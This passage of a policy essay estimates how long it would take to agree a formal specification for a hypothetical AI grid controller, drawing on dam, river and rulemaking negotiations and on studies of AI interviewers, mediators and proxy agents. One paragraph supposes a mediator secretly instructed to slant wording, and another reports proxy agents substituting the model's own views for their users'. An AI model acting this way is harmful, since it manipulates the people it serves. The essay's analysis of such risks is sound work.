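A sensible compromise might be a majority vote plus a limited veto. Any party could stop the deployment by presenting a scenario where the policy breaks a limit in the agreed specification, or where the specification clearly fails to reflect what that party asked for. A party that only wanted better terms would have to persuade the others.

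How much work a refusal creates depends on the reason for it. If somebody entered a wrong figure for the hospitals' gains, the solver can run again the same afternoon. If the households forgot to ask for something, the work goes back to elicitation, and an error in the world model sends it back further. If the review reveals a missing party, the work goes back almost to the start. A bare "no" doesn't distinguish between these cases, so people should be asked for a reason, both on the ballot and when they withdraw a controller that is already running.

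Some people will vote no on any version of the specification because they don't want an AI system running the grid at all. For Bachmann and colleagues, the first collective decision is whether to build and deploy an AI system in a given setting. Holding a vote on that question for the grid before elicitation starts would cost very little. It wouldn't bind anyone to accept the final controller, but if most households oppose the idea, the region can stop before spending a year on interviews and paying for a specification.

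## Estimating the delay from past negotiations

The nearest precedents for an agreement on running the grid are negotiated operating rules for other shared physical systems, and hydroelectric dams are probably the closest match. The operator wants to release water when electricity is expensive, anglers want a steady flow, and boaters want a full reservoir all summer. Most of the rules that settle these disputes are numbers, such as a minimum flow or a lowest permitted water level, and engineers can model what each limit would cost.

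Dam negotiations differ from the grid's in two ways. People run dams, so negotiators can leave a rule a little vague and trust the operator to apply it sensibly. The grid's parties can't, because a proof covers only what they have written down. Dam negotiators also compare and argue over tables of consequences, whereas the grid's parties would have to give a solver a figure for how much each of them gains. Both differences suggest that the grid's agreement would take longer to negotiate than a dam's, although AI tools may save some of the extra time.

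### Dams in British Columbia

The Canadian province of British Columbia began reviewing how its dams operated after environmental groups and others called for better protection of fish, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Water use planning*. Between 1999 and 2005, the utility BC Hydro prepared a water use plan for each of its 23 hydroelectric systems. Water Power Magazine's *Finding the right balance* (2005) reports that these systems have 30 facilities and account for about 90 per cent of the province's generation.

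For each plan, a committee of government agencies, First Nations, local groups and BC Hydro listed what its members wanted from the river. The committee turned each wish into a performance measure, engineers modelled different ways of running the dams, and the members compared the scores. At Elsie Lake, "maximise recreation" became the number of days between 24 May and 15 October when the reservoir's surface was between 327.5 and 329.5 metres, according to another Water Power Magazine article. This measure is easy to compute and debate, but it counts a wet Tuesday in October the same as a sunny Saturday in July. Unlike an optimiser, a committee can allow for the difference.

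The committees aimed for consensus but didn't need it. Under the province's *Water Use Plan Guidelines*, if the members disagreed, BC Hydro chose an operating regime and a public report recorded the disagreements and the reasons for them. The provincial Comptroller of Water Rights then reviewed the plan. Nobody could block a plan by refusing to sign, and Water Power Magazine suggests that this may be why people seemed more willing to work together. That is plausible, since holding out gained them little. It may also have led weaker parties to accept terms they disliked, because the alternative was to let BC Hydro choose.

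A 14-member committee met regularly for 18 months to draw up one such bargain, the plan for the Jordan River on Vancouver Island. Since 1971, a seven-kilometre stretch below one of the dams had received water only from spills and small creeks. The committee recommended a constant release of 0.25 cubic metres a second, which would improve about 5.5 kilometres of trout habitat. It also raised the minimum level of the main storage reservoir and asked BC Hydro to cut its discharges on some March weekends to benefit surfers at the river's mouth.

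BC Hydro forecast that releasing water for the trout would cost it C$414,000 a year in lost power, plus less than C$1 million for a valve. It also forecast that total generation across the four systems on Vancouver Island would not change, because two systems would gain power and two would lose it. If these forecasts were right, the old way of running the dams was some distance inside the Pareto frontier, because river users could gain without the island losing any power. The committee arranged for monitoring before and after the new flow began, and for a review six years after implementation.

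Some people pointed out that the same C$414,000 would do far more for fish in a neighbouring river. BC Hydro could not act on this because the process covered only its own operations. Plans in the Columbia region were similarly limited to how the dams ran and left out the dams' footprint, according to slides from the Ministry of Forest, Lands and Natural Resource Operations' *Columbia Basin Regional Advisory Committee Feb 2016* (2016). A narrow agenda makes agreement quicker, but it can exclude someone's main grievance. If the grid's managers rule out discussion of where power lines go, they may finish sooner and still face angry households.

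The Jordan River committee agreed on its final package, but one member, the T'Sou-ke First Nation, supported a different option for the sake of its treaty rights. It wanted the plant to use the river's water as it arrived instead of storing it. The T'Sou-ke probably gained from the agreement compared with the old operation, but they may have lost compared with what they believed the treaty entitled them to. A bargaining solver would have needed one of these two baselines as its disagreement point, and choosing between them could have taken a good part of the 18 months.

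The committee also left some decisions for later. In a very dry year there would not be enough water for both the river and the reservoir, so BC Hydro agreed to meet government agencies about a month before an expected shortage and decide which limits to relax. In an electricity emergency, or if a dam was at risk, it could operate the plant as it needed to. A verified controller could have similar provisions, such as handing control to people when reserves fall below a set level. But someone would have to define that level formally, and the specification would not cover what happens after the handover. The hospitals most need protection during January shortages, so they would probably want more than an agreement to discuss them.

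If each of the 14 members spent two days a month on meetings and reading, they would spend 504 person-days on the talks over 18 months. At £1,000 per person-day, that would cost about £500,000 before paying for the modellers and the facilitator, an amount the grid controller would earn in a day.

### How much of the time goes on negotiating

The full British Columbia programme was meant to take five years from November 1998. Conlin and Fields (2004), of BC Hydro, report in *Balancing Water Use* that 21 of the 23 plans were complete by April 2004. The overrun was modest for a programme of this size, and BC Hydro must have run many of the committees in parallel.

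A completed plan was not necessarily in force, though. BC Hydro's *Walter Hardman Water Use Plan* gives dates for one of the smaller steps in the programme. The planning project began in September 2003 and ended in February 2004. BC Hydro submitted the committee's report and a draft plan in August 2004, and the comptroller accepted the plan in March 2006. The planning project, which is the part that most resembles a negotiation, took about five months of the two and a half years. The report and draft took another six months, and the official review took 19.

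US law builds a similar pattern into hydropower licensing. The Federal Power Act requires a dam's owner to announce at least five years before its licence expires whether it will seek a new one, and to apply at least two years before expiry. That leaves three years or more for consulting people and studying the river, and two for the federal regulator to review the application. Negotiation and study overlap in the first period, because the parties argue about what to study and then about what the results mean. If the regulator hasn't decided by the expiry date, the owner can keep operating on annual licences under the old terms.

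Those annual licences make settling much less urgent for a dam's owner, who can go on selling power as before. The delay may still do the fish great harm. The grid's operator loses money by waiting, so it should be keener to settle than most dam owners, and the other parties will know this.

Official review is also where a proof could save the most time. An engineer at the regulator would no longer have to check that the controller stays within the agreed limits, and could concentrate on whether the limits and the world model are right. If that halved a 19-month review, it would save more time than skipping the entire Walter Hardman planning project.

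### The Colorado River after 2026

The Colorado River serves forty million people in seven US states, thirty tribes and Mexico. The rules for sharing its water in shortages and for running its two big reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire at the end of 2026. The states negotiated them in less than three years, and the rules have lasted nearly two decades (CalMatters, *Band aid not a cure*, 2026). Negotiations to replace them have gone much worse.

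The main division is between the Upper Basin states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the Lower Basin states (Arizona, California and Nevada). The federal government asked for a preliminary agreement by 11 November 2025 and a final one by mid-February 2026, so that new rules could start in October, according to the Missoula Current. The states had been talking for two years when they missed the November deadline, Aspen Journalism reported, and they also missed the February one.

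Each side blamed the other. The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser statement on the states not reaching agreement* (2026) says that the Upper Basin offered a compromise close to a federal recommendation, and that the Lower Basin rejected it and walked away. The Arizona Department of Water Resources replied that Arizona could not sacrifice its water security while "receiving virtually nothing in return".

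Better modelling would probably not have led to an agreement. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the big dams, had already built an online tool for designing operating rules and testing them against many possible future flows. Modelling can show that water use has to fall, but the states still have to decide who will use less.

With each month of talks, the states had less water to share and the fallback became harder to predict. After the February deadline passed, a group of conservation organisations including The Nature Conservancy warned that snowpack was at record lows and that the system had little margin for delay. By August, the two reservoirs together held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

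On the day of the February deadline, the Bureau of Reclamation announced that the government would go ahead without full agreement and finish by 1 October (*Interior Department moves forward on guidelines for Colorado River*, 2026). The government published its final environmental study at the end of July, after what Cohen (2026), in *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan*, described as years of stalled negotiations. The decision came on 21 August and sets detailed rules for only two years, within a broader ten-year framework (U.S. Department of the Interior, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026). Arizona's annual cut grows by 48 per cent to 760,000 acre-feet, about 27 per cent of its supply (ABC15, *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%*, 2026).

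The government finished more than a month before its own deadline and, by Aspen Journalism's count, about 33 months after the talks began. An authority that can impose a decision limits delay. But the states did not consent to the result, they will need new rules for 2029, and the plan may set off a "legal melee" (Snider, 2026, *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona*).

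The tribes are also in an awkward position. The deadlines were for a consensus among the seven states, but LaClair (2025) points out in *An Update on the Post-2026 Operating Guidelines* that the outcome has major implications for tribes that hold rights to the water. The Interior Department says it used ideas from the tribes and from both groups of states, which is worth something but falls far short of including the tribes in the negotiations.

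The grid's parties have a big advantage over the Colorado states because they are dividing a gain rather than a shortage. The comparison is more worrying if some party expects to do better without a deal. A state that thinks federal officials or a judge will favour it has little reason to sign, and the same might be true of a hospital that expects the regulator to order extra reserve.

### Negotiated and ordinary rulemaking in the United States

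Negotiations over dams and rivers provide good examples, but US federal agencies provide more cases. An agency normally drafts a regulation itself, publishes the draft for comment and then issues a final rule. In negotiated rulemaking, a committee of agency staff, companies, citizen groups and others first tries to agree on the draft. Supporters promised that this would produce rules faster and lead to fewer lawsuits.

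Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, tested both promises. By the end of 1996, agencies had announced 67 negotiated rulemakings. They had finished 35, abandoned 13 and were still working on 19. The 35 took an average of 835 days from announcement to final rule, with a median of 651. The quickest took 179 days and covered how drawbridges over the Chicago River operate, which makes it one of the closest to an operating rule for a shared physical system. In the slowest, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, one party walked out and the rule took nearly seven years.

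Coglianese compared negotiated rules with ordinary ones at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had negotiated more rules than any other agency. An earlier study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong had found that the EPA's more substantial rules took 1,108 days on average, while four negotiated ones took 778. Those four were unusually quick, since the average for all 12 of the EPA's finished negotiated rules was 1,013 days. Even that figure made negotiation look faster than it was, because Coglianese started counting later in the process than Kerwin and Furlong had.

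Philip Harter, who had developed the method, objected to the way Coglianese counted. For example, a rule on leaks from chemical equipment took 1,823 days partly because Congress changed the law in the meantime. Coglianese replied that ordinary rules have such delays too. Harter's objection is reasonable, but it doesn't change the result much. Without that rule, the other 11 average about 940 days. On the four rules that both studies measured, Coglianese's later starting date removed about 131 days. Adding those back gives 1,071 days, only five weeks less than the average for ordinary rules.

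A harder problem is that agencies chose which rules to negotiate. Schuck and Kochevar (2014) argue in *Reg Neg Redux* that agencies may have picked rules that were likely to be slow or end up in court anyway. If so, negotiation could have helped even though the averages look the same. Schuck had been an early proponent of negotiated rulemaking, in 1979. Coglianese had already considered this objection and found no sign that the negotiated rules were harder from the start. The law also favors easier cases, because an agency must consider whether a rule affects a limited number of interests and whether a committee is reasonably likely to agree (Congressional Research Service, *Negotiated Rulemaking*, 2006). A sample of 12 rules is too small for statistical adjustment to settle the question.

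The supporters' case looks weakest on lawsuits. Opponents challenged six of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court, compared with 26 per cent of all EPA rules issued between 1987 and 1991, and 35 per cent of the significant ones issued under two major environmental laws between 1980 and 1991. These figures don't show that negotiating causes lawsuits, because even if the true rate for negotiated rules were 35 per cent, six or more of the 12 would be challenged about one time in five. But a government review had claimed that negotiation cut the rate to 20 per cent, and at that rate the chance of six or more challenges would be only about 2 per cent.

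Schuck and Kochevar note that Coglianese relied on one appeals court's records, which may have missed some challenges to ordinary rules. Harter told Congress that nobody had ever challenged a negotiated rule that the agency issued without changes. Coglianese answered that outsiders had done so. After companies and environmental groups agreed on limits for wood furniture coatings, three chemical industry associations that had not been on the committee went to court over a list of chemicals in the rule.

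Committee members also sued. An asbestos industry group signed the final statement on asbestos in schools, then challenged the rule. In the talks on chemical leaks, the industry overlooked an issue with compressors, then raised it in a lawsuit. An EPA official told Coglianese that he had noticed the oversight during the talks. A grid operator's engineer who spotted a gap in the hospitals' specification might also keep quiet about it.

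Another of Coglianese's examples is a coal plant near the Grand Canyon. In 1991 the EPA proposed that the plant cut its sulphur emissions by 70 per cent, averaged over 30 days. Environmental groups wanted 90 per cent, averaged over three hours. After two months of intense talks, the sides agreed on 90 per cent averaged over a full year, which gave the plant time to make up for bad weeks. The compromise was possible because both sides understood that the time window mattered as much as the percentage, which is also true of the hospitals' limit on power cuts. Five water and irrigation districts that bought the plant's electricity had not been at the talks and sued over the cost. The court upheld the rule about a year and a half after the EPA issued it.

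Schuck and Kochevar also cite a study in which participants in negotiated rulemaking spent nearly twice as much, relative to their resources, as participants in ordinary rulemaking. A tenants' group would find this harder to bear than a grid operator would. The Congressional Research Service reports that participants in negotiated rulemaking were happier with the quality of the information and more likely to feel that they had influenced the rule. These benefits matter in a system that depends on consent, even if an estimate of the delay doesn't include them.

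### Drawing a range for the grid

| Case | Parties | Time | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan River plan | 14 committee members | 18 months in committee | C$414,000 a year in lost power, and a valve | Agreement, though one First Nation preferred another option |
| Walter Hardman plan | Local committee and BC Hydro | 5 months of planning, 6 of drafting, 19 of review | Mostly staff time | Plan in force |
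| US dam relicensing | Owner, agencies and river users | At least 3 years before applying, 2 for review | Studies and staff time | New licence, with old terms continuing if it is late |
| Colorado River, 2007 rules | Seven states | Under 3 years | Mostly staff time | Rules lasting nearly two decades |
| Colorado River, after 2026 | Seven states; 30 tribes and Mexico also affected | About 33 months | Talks failed while reservoirs fell | Federal rules for two years |
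| US negotiated rules | Normally up to 25 | Median 21 months | Nearly twice the usual burden on participants | 35 finished, 13 abandoned, 19 pending |
| Ordinary EPA rules | Anyone may comment | Average 36 months | Lower burden on participants | About a third of significant rules challenged |

Starting with Coglianese's cases, the largest complete set in this table, and using the other rows to adjust the estimate is better than averaging all the rows. The rows measure different things, and an average would give the Colorado River as much weight as 35 regulations.

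The middle half of the 35 finished rules took between 421 and 1,107 days, or about 14 to 36 months. The Jordan River's 18 months in committee and the 33 months on the Colorado both fall within that range. The fastest cases, Walter Hardman's planning project and the Chicago drawbridges, took five or six months. Together, these cases suggest that agreeing a specification for the grid would take between six months and three years, with a median of a little under two years.

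The median covers only the 35 rules that agencies finished, so it leaves out 13 cases that were abandoned and 19 that were still pending. Counting the abandoned cases as never finishing raises the median to about 850 days, or 28 months, across 48 cases. This is somewhat harsh, since agencies dropped some of the 13 before talks began. Including the pending cases might raise the median further, but many had started recently and would have been unfinished however well they were going.

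But contested cases are more likely to be written up, which biases the median upward. Before the water use plans, BC Hydro often dealt with a complaint by talking to whoever had made it. Sometimes that solved the problem, and nobody published a report with dates. If there was one quick, unrecorded settlement for every four of the 48 recorded cases, adding those 12 brings the median back down to about 660 days, almost exactly where it started.

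Nobody knows how many settlements were quiet, but the exercise is a useful check on how much the number matters. A first agreement on an AI grid controller would probably attract too much attention to be a quiet settlement, so it makes sense to lean towards the longer figure. Two years is a fair central estimate. The managers should also allow for about a one-in-four chance that the parties never agree, since 13 of the 48 cases were abandoned, and decide at the start who would then have the authority to choose. That authority should come with an early deadline, because the Colorado states had one and still lost more than two years.

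A two-year negotiation might not delay deployment by a full two years. If a regulator would otherwise spend three years deciding whether to allow the deployment, the negotiation could replace much of that work, as it did at the EPA, where negotiated rules took about as long as ordinary ones. An AI system in charge of a region's electricity would almost certainly need official approval, so the negotiation would probably delay its start by only months, provided that the regulator took part from the beginning and didn't start its own review from scratch afterward.

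## Consulting people faster with online dialogues and AI

Most of the negotiations behind the two-year estimate took place before AI could interview people or draft a compromise. Software can now do some of that work in days. How much time it saves depends on whether the task is collecting views (learning what people want and why), finding common ground (a proposal that most people on every side support) or obtaining binding consent. Binding consent is harder to get because somebody with the authority to refuse has to accept the whole agreement, including the parts they dislike, and stick to it even when a shortage makes that expensive.

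The evidence that AI helps is good for collecting views, promising for common ground and very thin for binding consent.

### What a citizens' assembly costs

A citizens' assembly usually has between 50 and 200 members (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*). *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) estimates that an assembly can take months to arrange and cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. For example, an assembly with 200 members and a budget of $300,000 would cost $1,500 a member, and one with 100 members and a budget of $1 million would cost $10,000 a member.

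Consultation about an algorithm can take much longer. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how patients, doctors and advocates helped to rewrite the formula that allocates donated kidneys in the United States, a process that took 20 years. The new formula weighs ten variables, and medical practitioners and patient groups praised it widely. Few cases come closer to a negotiated specification with lives at stake. At the grid's rate, a 20-year delay would cost £4 billion.

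For the grid, the delay again matters far more than the budget. Waiting four months for an assembly would cost about £67 million if nothing else were holding up the start. A faster method is therefore worth having even if it costs as much to run as an assembly.

### Two weeks and $10,000

Konya and colleagues' method is much faster. It relies on collective dialogues, online sessions in which people answer open questions and then vote on each other's answers. The team used it three times with the US public, to write guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each run took about two weeks, cost about $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 people.

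A run started with 200 to 300 people who matched the US population on census measures. They learned about the issue, discussed it and said what they wanted. If 250 people all voted on each other's answers to one question, they would cast more than 62,000 votes, so each person voted on a small sample and software estimated the rest.

The software then looked for answers with support across the whole population, using a method called bridging-based ranking. Each answer r receives a score:

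score(r) = minimum over groups g of (share of g that agrees with r)

Suppose 95 per cent of younger people and 55 per cent of older people agree with one answer, while 72 and 70 per cent agree with another. The second answer wins because its lowest agreement in either group is 70 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the first, although the first has more support overall if the groups are the same size.

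GPT-4 turned the winning answers into draft clauses, and the organisers chose which to keep. Experts corrected the draft, a second dialogue produced further changes, and about 1,000 people then voted on the resulting guidelines. Between 75 and 81 per cent supported them. Support was at least 70 per cent in every age, gender, religious, racial, education and party group.

These figures are impressive for two weeks' work, but the participation was shallow. The budget comes to less than $7 a person, and participants earned $12 to $15 an hour, so they spent about half an hour each on average even if the whole budget went on their pay. That is enough time to react to a proposal, but probably not to work out how a reserve margin would affect a heating bill.

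The grid project could afford a deeper consultation. Paying 1,500 people £15 an hour for four hours each would cost £90,000, which the controller would earn in about four hours. Enríquez and colleagues argue that rushing the work of understanding other people's views defeats much of the purpose of deliberation. They may be right, but households can do that work over several weeks while the modellers are busy, without delaying the project.

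A harder problem is that bridging-based ranking finds what people already agree on. In the grid dispute, nearly every household and hospital would support both a reliable supply for hospitals and affordable bills, but they disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. Konya and colleagues similarly write that finding common ground in peace talks makes the difficult issues more manageable, but that the final agreement often includes trade-offs as well.

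Several of these researchers' colleagues have since tried such methods in much harder conditions. From April to July 2024, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, including people from Gaza. They produced joint demands to world leaders that at least 84 per cent of participants on each side supported. That level of agreement is remarkable given the timing, though the participants had already chosen to work for peace, and the demands were addressed to other people. The process also took months instead of two weeks.

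Larger exercises have mostly measured opinions. In October 2024, about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed 19 proposals about AI agents for the technology company Meta, while about 1,000 others answered the same surveys without deliberating (Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*). The comparison group makes it easier to tell what deliberation changed. In several countries, participants became more positive about AI's benefits. They still found the technical parts difficult, so the public may also struggle to discuss failure probabilities.

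Recruitment can also bias the result. OpenAI funded experiments in democratic input to AI and reported that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. Most teams also had serious difficulty reaching people who lacked internet access or digital skills. In a consultation about the grid, these might include elderly people with old storage heaters, who have a lot to lose from a badly timed interruption.

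A bigger sample doesn't help home ventilator patients much either. A dialogue with 1,500 people has only about a one-in-four chance of including one. Even if it did, bridging-based ranking wouldn't protect that person unless the organisers had counted ventilator patients as a group.

### AI interviewers

An interview can go deeper than a dialogue, and AI lets a project hold far more interviews. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) used a voice-based AI interviewer to hold more than 90 interviews in two days. Each lasted 45 minutes and covered the person's life, experiences and views on three work issues, including the minimum wage. The interviewer followed a script but could ask follow-up questions.

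Comparing the AI with a single human interviewer overstates the AI's advantage. At five hours an interview, one person would need nearly three months to do the same work, and the delay could cost the grid more than £45 million. With that much at stake, the managers would hire more people. Ten interviewers could finish in about six working days, so the AI would save less than a week, worth perhaps £2 million or £3 million.

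The advantage is greater with thousands of interviews. Interviewing 5,000 households would take human staff about 25,000 hours, so no project would attempt it. With AI, the grid's managers could ask all of them which rooms they heat, who is at home during the day and what happened in the last power cut. Boston's school district lacked this kind of detail about its families.

A consultation that produces 5,000 transcripts still needs someone to make sense of them. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that AI helped the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. Weinberg also warns that summarising software tends to lose unusual views and make people sound more united than they are. In one hypothetical example, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan raise a concern about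 one immigrant neighbourhood, and the software puts them under "community impact".

His remedies are to show people how the software classified what they said, let them correct it, and reject any tool that loses rare views more often than human analysts do. The grid's managers could cheaply test for lost views by adding 20 transcripts from people with unusual medical equipment to the 5,000 and counting how many of their concerns reach the summary.

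Fulay and colleagues did not set out to compare their AI interviewer with a skilled human, so their study can't show whether it learns as much. It is probably good enough for interviewing households. But the most useful thing the operator's engineers say may be a passing remark that the world model represents a transformer incorrectly, so a human expert should interview them, or at least read the transcripts the same day and call them back.

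### AI mediators

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which a team at Google DeepMind published in 2024. Tessler and colleagues, some of whom built it, explain how it works. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. A second model, trained on earlier participants' choices, predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the winner or the top few. People then write criticisms, and the system uses them to repeat the process.

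This is much like the bargaining solver, except that it chooses among statements instead of policies and predicts people's preferences from a paragraph. Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election, which relies on these predictions, contributed more to the statements' popularity than any other part of the system. If the second model mispredicts someone's preferences, perhaps because they write in non-standard English, their simulated vote will be wrong. The researchers suggest letting people see and correct their predicted rankings.

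More than 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were also less divided afterwards. The machine at first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, then gave minorities somewhat more than their proportional share after receiving the criticisms.

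The machine drafts a statement in seconds, while a human mediator needs several minutes, but this saves almost no time in a negotiation that lasts months. It could save more time by handling groups too big for any human mediator. As an idea for further research, Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements ten at a time. However, if one person at every table has the same concern, it could disappear in the first round even though 100 residents share it.

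Some critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises the philosopher Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data, the target and the voting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. In Tessler and colleagues' design, the voting rule is separate from the language models, so at least its assumptions are easy to inspect and change. The grid's parties could choose a rule that protects small groups more.

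Manipulation is a more practical worry. An operator that pays for the mediator could instruct it to prefer phrases such as "a reasonable level of reserve", which sound fair but commit the operator to very little. The Habermas Machine's developers found no relationship between any bias in its statements and how people changed their minds. That is reassuring about accidental bias, but a deliberately slanted mediator would need a separate test. The parties could reduce the risk by choosing the mediator jointly, publishing its instructions and all its drafts, and letting each party run a rival model on the same opinions.

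Agreeing on a statement is easier than making a deal. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) studied a situation closer to the grid's problem, in which people had something to trade. In the study, 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, and an AI played the angry buyer. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator from a group of 50 volunteers recruited online, and some had no mediator.

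Each side divided 100 points among the issues according to how much it cared about each. The buyer gave 57 points to getting a refund and 14 to keeping its bad review online. The average seller gave 39 points to refusing the refund and 30 to having the review removed. If the seller refuses the refund and the review stays up, the two sides get a combined 53 points on these issues. A good mediator would notice that they get 87 if the seller pays the refund and the buyer removes the review.

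The AI mediators suggested significantly more trade-offs than the human mediators and reduced negative emotion more. However, there was only marginal evidence that they helped people achieve larger joint gains when larger gains were possible. The human mediators were novices, so the study doesn't show how AI compares with professionals. Sellers' priorities were also unstable, with an average correlation of 0.58 between their rankings before and after the dispute, where 1 means no change. A mediator relying on the first rankings could have steered some sellers towards a deal they no longer wanted.

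### AI agents for people who are absent

Even a fast process needs people to turn up, and many households won't. An AI agent could interview people once and then take part in later discussions for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this by asking 746 people in the United States to divide an AI safety budget among four priorities. Each person tried three methods: joining the discussion themselves, sending an agent, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone.

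On a ten-point scale, people rated taking part themselves 7.6 on average, sending an agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The researchers report that agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part in person, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent comes from a questionnaire filled in after each method. When people compared all three methods directly, agents closed a little over half of the satisfaction gap.

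Taking part in person also meant talking only to four AI agents, which may have made it less appealing than a meeting with other people. When the researchers asked people to compare agents with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly.

Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, although one felt that it "was steamrolled". A separate experiment suggests how that can happen. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions among agents for simulated people and measured how close the final budget came to what each person wanted. Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write at length, cooperate less or state their preferences as numbers. Speaking later also helped, and agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on any of the four other models.

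On the grid, a hospital trust with a good lawyer and an expensive model could therefore win reserve capacity from households that accepted the default settings. Giving every party the same model and a fixed number of words would remove some of this advantage. Anthis and colleagues suggest similar "speaking budgets", but nobody has yet shown how well they work.

The researchers had first asked the agents to write policies in ordinary language. The agents agreed so readily that all 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents ended at the earliest possible round. Real disagreement appeared only when the agents had to divide a fixed budget, where more for one priority meant less for another. The grid's managers should expect the same, so if a group of agents quickly approves a statement about fairness and reliability, the managers should ask the agents to specify what it means in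 megawatts.

In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found other problems on a public website where agents debate for their users. An agent can join a discussion on its own, using what it remembers about its user, or interview the user about the topic first. Opinions written from memory were more alike than those based on a fresh interview, with an average similarity of 0.745 versus 0.649 (1 means identical). In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents acting alone began with the same four words. The interview group included only 33 opinions, but the difference suggests that agents without fresh instructions fall back on the model's own views. Agents with longer general profiles of their users didn't write more distinctive opinions.

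Users could correct their agents at any time, and the website emailed them each week with something to check. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents it hosted ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been content, but some may never have opened the emails, so it would be unwise to treat silence as approval of a decision such as turning down a household's heating.

*Habermolt*'s winning statements also tended to be vague. Two AI judges rated how ready they were to put into practice, giving averages of 2.2 and 1.5 on a scale where 2 means a direction without specifics and 5 means a drafted policy. Asking a single AI to write a specific statement raised the averages to 3.9 and 2.9. One judge rated the specific statements as much less representative of the agents' views, but the other rated them about the same, so the conflict between being specific and being representative may be weaker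 than the first judge's ratings suggest. A formal specification would have to be more specific than any of these statements.

A further risk of using fully simulated people, whom a model invents from a demographic description, is that the overall result can be right while the estimates for each group are wrong. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size. In the first, 80 per cent of people prefer option A, and in the second, 20 per cent do. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still correctly predicts that half the population prefers A, but its estimate for each group is wrong by 60 percentage points. If the groups were homes with and without electric heating, the controller would protect the wrong homes.

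The managers in this hypothetical example should test simulated households before using them, by interviewing a few hundred real ones and comparing the answers group by group. The smallest groups, for which simulation would be most convenient, will have too few real answers to compare, so simulation is least reliable for them. It could still be useful for finding problems. An AI playing a ventilator patient shouldn't have a vote, but it might suggest a dangerous scenario that nobody had considered, and a real patient or nurse could then say whether it matters.

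### From support to consent

Few of these experiments tested whether people would accept a result they opposed, but Fulay and colleagues did so in a study of 181 people. Some participants explored a chart that arranged interviewees by how strongly they probably supported a proposal, and could listen to clips of the interviewees describing their own lives. Everyone then saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Participants who had used the chart saw the decisions as more legitimate, trusted the process more and felt they understood others better. But the chart did not consistently make them more willing to talk to people they disagreed with, and seeing the range of views sometimes drew attention to divisions.

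This is useful evidence about what political scientists call losers' consent, the losing side's willingness to accept a decision. The grid's managers could let households hear from hospital patients before the vote, and let hospital managers hear from people who can't afford their heating. But the participants were online workers who weren't bound by the decisions, and it is easier to call a decision fair when it won't raise your bill.

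The most direct test should come from the AI & Democracy Foundation's project for Safeguarded AI, led by Aviv Ovadya, who also worked on the $10,000 dialogues. The foundation's *Adoption* describes the project's purpose as designing and coordinating "deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications for advanced AI systems". ARIA (2024) planned for projects of this kind to start in March 2025 and last up to 18 months, so they would have ended by about September 2026.

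As of December 2026, the foundation does not appear to have published a specification from the project, or any figures for its cost, duration or errors. Its related material includes a guide for organisations that want to commission a deliberative process. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sets out levels for judging how democratic a decision about AI is, but it predates the project and doesn't test whether citizens can agree on a formal limit. The foundation is also exploring "case law" for AI, in which people's judgements about particular cases guide a system. That could suit the grid well, since hospital staff are better at judging a particular case, such as a January evening, than at judging a formula.

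If results appear, it would be more helpful to know how many hours each participant spent, how often the formal specification allowed something participants had meant to forbid, and whether organisations with the power to refuse signed it, than to know what share of participants liked the process.

Until then, we have little reason to think that AI can greatly shorten the final bargaining. An AI mediator might have found a trade that the Colorado River states had missed, but it couldn't have authorized a governor to accept less water.

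It is safest to save time before the bargaining starts. The grid's managers could run AI interviews and a two-week dialogue with households while the modellers are working, then give the results to human representatives who have the authority to sign. Once the representatives have a draft agreement, a second dialogue could ask households about its terms, including the price. This would take another two weeks, and the delay would cost the grid up to £7.7 million. If most households reject the draft, the representatives, unlike Boston's school officials, will find out while they can still change it.

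## Updating a specification and reusing it elsewhere

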